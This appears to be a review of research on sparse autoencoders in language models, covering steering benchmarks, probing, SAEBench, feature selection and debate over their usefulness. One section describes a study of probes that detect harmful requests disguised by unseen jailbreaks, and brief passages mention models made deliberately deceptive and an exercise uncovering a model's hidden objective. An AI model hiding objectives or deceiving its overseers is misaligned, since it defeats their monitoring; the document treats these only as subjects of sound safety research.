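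$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}\Big) \times \text{probability}, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}} .$$

A high output score means amplifying the feature makes the model likely to produce one of the feature's words. The calculation takes about six seconds per feature and needs no labelled examples.

One feature at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering with it has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair at layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Steering with it produces a sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. Few features score highly on both measures, and input features dominate the first half of the model while output features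 dominate the last third.

On Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues dropped every concept whose feature had an output score below 0.1. This raised the SAE's average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a factor of 1.2. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with AxBench's published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which their own rerun had exceeded even without filtering.

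They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why the rerun scored higher. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's scores and then averages across responses, whereas they average each criterion over a concept's responses first and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one response scores 2, 0 and 2 on the three criteria and another scores 0, 2 and 2. AxBench gives each response zero, so the average is zero. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first never produces a lower score for the same text, and it often produces a higher one.

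The other methods' scores came from AxBench, without this change. At layer 31, the filtered SAE scored 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.401, but the two scores are not on the same scale. They also cover different concepts, since ReFT-r1's average includes all 500 and the SAE's includes only those that passed the filter. Arad and colleagues do not report how many passed. In a separate sample from all layers, a threshold ten times lower already removed about 60% of features.

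Their central point still holds despite these problems. A feature's effect on the output is a better guide to its usefulness for steering than the texts that activate it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) likewise found that easily computed statistics partly predict which features will steer consistently with few side effects. The predictions were weakest on Gemma-2-2B, one of AxBench's two models.

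### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each tag, they looked for features that fire on many tokens of the tagged posts. They scored each match by how reliably the feature indicates the tag and how many of the tagged posts it detects, with a correction for rare tags. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with very low output scores, and selected the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

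On several forums, clamping these features in Gemma-2-9B gave average scores close to LoRA's AxBench scores of about 0.6. Prompting still scored higher. The researchers had tuned their settings on layer 32 but not layer 17, and the method worked on both.

When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model with its "alcohol" feature clamped answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave this response a good score, 1.5. The judge also made mistakes. For example, it gave a biography of Walt Disney as a small bird who grew up among finches zero for the concept of ornithology.

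Part of the improvement comes from easier concepts. A one-word tag is simpler to express and judge than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions, and prompting also scored higher on the tags. But easier concepts do not explain all of the improvement, because on the concept criterion alone the SAE features nearly caught up with prompting, which they had not done with Neuronpedia's labels. The output score contributed only modestly, so good labels may account for much of the improvement that Arad and colleagues attribute to their filter.

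Matching LoRA's score is also less impressive than it sounds. That score was measured on AxBench's own concepts, and later work suggests that LoRA can score much higher. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a tuned LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-2B, compared with the roughly 0.64 that Wu and colleagues found. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with SAEs, so their result may also depend on the model.

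AxBench starts with a concept, and the SAE has to steer towards it with whatever feature it has. Both replies instead keep only the concepts for which the SAE has a promising feature, and measure how well it steers on those. This is a reasonable test for a researcher exploring what a model represents, but it is less helpful to a developer who needs one particular behaviour. If a filter kept 30% of the concepts at an average score of 0.546 and the SAE scored zero on the rest, the average over all concepts would be 0.16, about what AxBench found. Scoring the other methods on the same filtered concepts would show whether SAEs now match them or those concepts are simply easier.

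### Steering with many features

AxBench and both replies steer with one feature at a time, although an SAE may split a concept across several similar features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, therefore built steering vectors from many features. They selected features that differ between positive and negative examples, then added others with similar decoder directions.

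On Llama-2-7B, one such vector steered sentiment successfully in 66.9% of cases, against 45.0% for difference-in-means. The gap was smaller on Gemma-2-2B, at 50.5% against 42.5% for the best SAE vector. Difference-in-means was slightly ahead on that model in a task involving conflicting knowledge. Adding the similar features usually helped by only a point or two, so most of the advantage came from the initial combination of features. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) also reports gains from optimising over sparse features. The sparse method beat a dense version on five of six kinds of learning task, judged by AxBench's three criteria.

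These vectors can even beat a prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) had models write a discussion question of a chosen type, such as a question about causes or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, vectors built from 100 SAE features produced the right type more often than a prompt instruction for five of the seven types. Morise reported results at the steering strength that worked best on the evaluation topics, which somewhat favours steering. All of these methods also need labelled examples of the target behaviour.

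### Whether prompting is a fair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models specifically to follow instructions. AxBench also has GPT-4o-mini write a careful prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples. The prompt instructs the model to mention the concept even where it seems out of place.

The objection matters if the aim is to learn how a model represents concepts, because a feature that steers less well than a prompt may still be meaningful. But if the aim is to change the model's behavior, the training that makes prompting effective is a reason to use prompts, and Jørgensen and Hansen accept that the comparison is important for most practical applications. Steering could still be useful where prompts fail, for instance when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, but AxBench does not test that.

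Nor does the objection explain why SAEs lost to ReFT-r1, which adds a direction to the same activations and gets no help from a prompt. And prompting is no longer the ceiling. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changes some tokens a lot and others hardly at all. Ordinary steering pushes every token equally. Their method, A-PSR, learns a direction $z$ for each layer and a small detector that decides how strongly to apply it to each token:

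$$h' = h + \alpha \, \max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)\, z .$$

Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $z$ so that the activations match those the prompt would produce. The table compares A-PSR with other methods on the layer-20 concepts. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce the intervention from a written instruction, and RePS trains a single steering vector on preferences between responses.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
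|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

A-PSR beats prompting by expressing the concept more strongly, although on the smaller model its answers are noticeably less relevant to the instruction. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the steering strength together with the direction and applies the vector only to tokens in the prompt. This scored higher on AxBench than steering the whole text.

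The RePS vector is the most informative comparison for SAEs because both methods add one fixed direction at one layer. On the larger model, RePS scores 0.892 and the SAE scores 0.191. Adding a direction can therefore steer well, and the SAE's low score comes mainly from the direction it uses. RePS needs labelled examples to find a better direction, but these cost less than a cent per concept at AxBench's prices.

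## Do reconstruction, sparsity and readable labels predict usefulness?

AxBench and the unlearning tests compared SAEs with other methods, but most of them used too few SAEs to show whether those with better reconstruction, sparsity or labels are also more useful. Testing that requires scoring many SAEs both on these measures and on a task.

### Better reconstruction, similar probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs as detectors on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those features. They compared the results with those of probes trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression,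 nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

The researchers tried every available method on each task, kept the one that did best on validation data, and tested it on new data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the methods to measure what SAEs add. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUROC on new data.

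The researchers had expected SAEs to help when the training data is poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less room to fit noise. They tested SAE probes with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, and with up to half of the training labels flipped. The probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. In a task that required detecting the phrase "living room", one SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

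Kantamneni and colleagues tested reconstruction directly by comparing eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but probes trained on them were only slightly better, and the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

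The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, and several early results looked promising until they improved the baseline. For example, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks when they used each feature's strength on the last token, and on 19.6% when they used its highest strength over the whole text. That share fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also use the whole text.

### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One measure is a standardized version of Farrell and colleagues' biology experiment. For this measure, *SAEBench* tries 16 combinations of settings on each SAE and, like Muhamed and colleagues, reports the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy reached without harming answers to unrelated MMLU questions.

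SAE designs that reconstructed activations well did not reliably do well on the other measures. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs at the same sparsity, but it did best on five of the eight measures at commonly used sparsity levels. The original SAE design had the worst reconstruction but was about as good as the others at unlearning.

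Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and labels, but made most SAE designs worse at keeping separate concepts in separate features. Unlearning performance depended heavily on the layer. Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 19 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model scored near zero regardless of dictionary size.

Karvonen and colleagues regard good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could have one entry for every possible activation, so it would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature but explain nothing.

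The benchmark is better for comparing SAEs with one another than for showing that they are useful, since simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. Its unlearning score also uses only one set of questions, because Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on the other available sets.

### Harmful intent under unseen jailbreaks

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a detailed study of one safety task. They tried to detect prompts that ask for harmful help, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak.

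The 4,046 training prompts were built from harmful requests in the HarmBench collection and ordinary instructions in the Alpaca collection. Some harmful prompts had one of four jailbreaks added, and some harmful-looking prompts were made harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other collections and included two jailbreaks and two ways of making prompts harmless that were not in the training data. The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

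A linear probe on the raw activations generalised better than probes on a few SAE features, contrary to what the team had hoped. They thought the linear probe might pick up accidental patterns in the training data and fail on new jailbreaks, and hoped the SAE probes would rely on concepts such as danger and violence. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes on single features failed to fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

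The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$. A probe with direction $w$ then computes

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i),$$

so it can draw on every feature in the dictionary. If it still does worse than a probe on $x$, the cause can't be that someone picked too few features or the wrong ones. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, performance fell by only 0.002 on new prompts of the familiar kind but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts. The probe on raw activations had ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in at most one pair in a thousand. With the reconstruction, this happened in about one pair in twenty.

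An SAE can lose this information and have a low reconstruction error because the error is an average over all directions. Suppose an activation has 1,000 independent coordinates that vary equally, and only one of them carries harmful intent. An SAE that copies the other 999 perfectly and always replaces that one with its mean has an error of 0.1%, but no probe on its reconstruction can detect harmful intent. In real data, tests on examples similar to the training data may not reveal the problem, because a probe can rely on other patterns that correlate with harmful intent until the jailbreaks change.

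Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the sparse probes' failure was due to the SAEs. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, or the SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly. The comparison also understates the value of SAEs, because inspecting their features helped the team improve the linear probe's training data. The team noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and removed this and other misleading cues before training the linear probe, which would presumably have learned them too.

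### Sparsity

Training an SAE to be sparse can make its features worse detectors. Every pig is a mammal, so a feature for pigs and a feature for mammals would both fire on the word "pig". An SAE can be sparser if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. A detector that uses the mammal feature will then miss pigs, and the feature's label won't show this exception.

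In SAEBench, absorption declined as L0 rose, and two measures of how cleanly an SAE separates concepts were best at an L0 above 400. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise got better probes from SAEs with a higher L0. But features were often easier to interpret at a low L0. Karvonen and colleagues found no single L0 that suited every task and suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise.

Sparsity seems to matter less for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen found little difference between very sparse Gemma Scope SAEs (L0 of about 10) and less sparse ones. AxBench had used less sparse SAEs because those were the ones with labels on Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen's result suggests that this choice did not cause the SAEs' low steering scores in AxBench.

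### Readable labels

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six sparsity levels. They measured each SAE's label quality and how well 100 of its features steered on AxBench's scale. They then compared the SAEs in pairs, using Kendall's rank coefficient. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

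where $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more readable SAE also steered better and $D$ is the number in which it steered worse. The result was 0.298, which means that the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. Guessing would be right in 50%, so readability has some value as a predictor but is a poor basis for choosing between two SAEs.

Wang and colleagues found the strongest association between readability and steering among the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 above 500, the coefficient was slightly negative but not significant. These results are compatible with Jørgensen and Hansen's, although Jørgensen and Hansen present theirs as contrary. Wang and colleagues measured whether readability predicts steering among SAEs of similar sparsity, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen measured whether steering changes with sparsity. Each sparsity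 group in Wang and colleagues' study had only 15 SAEs, spread over three language models, so differences between the models may explain part of the association.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. These features steered 52.5% better on average than those chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score, and among them the link between readability and steering disappeared. This may be partly a statistical effect, since selecting only strong features leaves less variation for readability to explain. But the result agrees with Arad and colleagues' finding that the texts that activate a feature are a poor predictor of its effect on the output.

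A high average label score can also hide bad features. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features are easy to label because each fires on one particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features fire all the time and do all the reconstruction. The average score would be excellent, but the labels would explain almost nothing about a typical activation. The researchers recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it fires.

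### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known, random directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common, which supports the worry that an SAE may have no feature for a rare and dangerous topic.

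They then trained restricted SAEs on real activations. In some, they fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values. In others, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The table compares the scores they report for these baselines with those of ordinary SAEs.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
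| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label quality | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and sparing related ones | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. But these results don't show that ordinary SAEs are no better than random ones. The unrestricted half of each network still learned from data, and a cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves a lot of room for change. A direction that meets this limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also did not test unlearning or steering on AxBench.

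In a related check, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. The feature labels were only slightly worse than those for the trained model, but the features were much worse at detecting known concepts.

### Choosing features from activations

People usually choose features for steering or unlearning by comparing how strongly each one activates on two sets of texts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that these comparisons do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do.

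Suppose an intervention adds a small vector $\Delta$ to the activation $x$. A model output $F(x)$, such as the log-probability of an answer, then changes by roughly $\Delta \cdot \nabla F(x)$, where the gradient $\nabla F(x)$ gives the slope of $F$ in every direction. We observe $F$ only at the activations that ordinary prompts produce. If those activations never differ in the direction of $\Delta$, another function could match $F$ on all of them and still have a very different slope along $\Delta$. Any score computed from the observed activations and outputs would be the same for both functions.

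Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature with the highest activation-based score barely changes this, but zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but their overall figures are consistent with it. Across four model-SAE pairs, predictions from linear probes got the direction of the effect right in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from gradients. The probes' rate may be below half because they use only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that fires only on earlier ones.

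Computing a gradient takes only one backward pass through the model per prompt, so this improvement requires little compute. Using gradients to choose features had already worked slightly better for Farrell and colleagues on their older model.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

After the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They wrote that this result alone would not have been enough, and also cited the probing, unlearning and AxBench results. They planned to work instead on comparing models with one another, on models that researchers deliberately made deceptive, and on models that reason at length before answering. They kept SAEs as a tool, and Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* nine months later.

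The negative results are not entirely independent, because some of the papers share authors. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Arthur Conmy co-wrote SAEBench and the harmful-intent study. Nanda also co-wrote the probing paper, and Conmy co-wrote the unlearning paper.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic and another author of SAEBench, disagreed with the team's interpretation in an exchange copied into the post's comments. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and its failure would count against interpretability in general rather than against SAEs.

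A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post similarly objected that the model may not represent a concept as a direction at the chosen layer, or that the concept may be a combination of many features. Either would hurt a probe limited to a few features more than a probe that can use the whole activation.

Nanda replied to Marks that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause. Marks's objection is reasonable for the probes that used only a few features. It does not apply to the probes trained on the reconstruction, which could use all the features and would have lost nothing if the SAE were perfect.

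Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features. For example, if a classifier guesses people's professions partly from their gender, a researcher could read the features' descriptions and remove the features about gender, without needing any examples labelled by gender. Marks helped show that this works, but acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the texts also works well.

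### Finding concepts nobody has named

Most of these tests start from a concept someone has already named, so they don't measure the SAE's advantage of working without labelled examples. Tom McGrath, another participant in the exchange, called unsupervised learning "the only way to actually learn something new". Peng and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

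Kantamneni and colleagues looked for evidence of this use by inspecting the features that best predicted the labels in two of their datasets. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one feature fired on ungrammatical text. Its output often differed from the label, and many of these sentences had been labelled grammatical but were not. The majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the regression had been trained on the wrong labels. Over all sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

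The other dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. One of the best features for telling them apart fired mainly on punctuation, which led the researchers to a flaw in the data. The ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones often ended with a space.

Ordinary logistic regression could find both faults. The researchers listed the sentences where the classifier disagreed with CoLA's labels, and many were again mislabelled. For the second dataset, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Marks mentions that, similarly, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in an exercise where teams had to discover a model's hidden objective.

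SAEs still had practical advantages. Kantamneni and Engels found the faults much more easily with them, because Neuronpedia already had tools for inspecting features. They also expect their logistic-regression method to miss a fault that is only the second or third most important pattern in the data, because it finds a single direction, while an SAE lists many features separately. They think SAEs might win a contest to do many such investigations in a short time.
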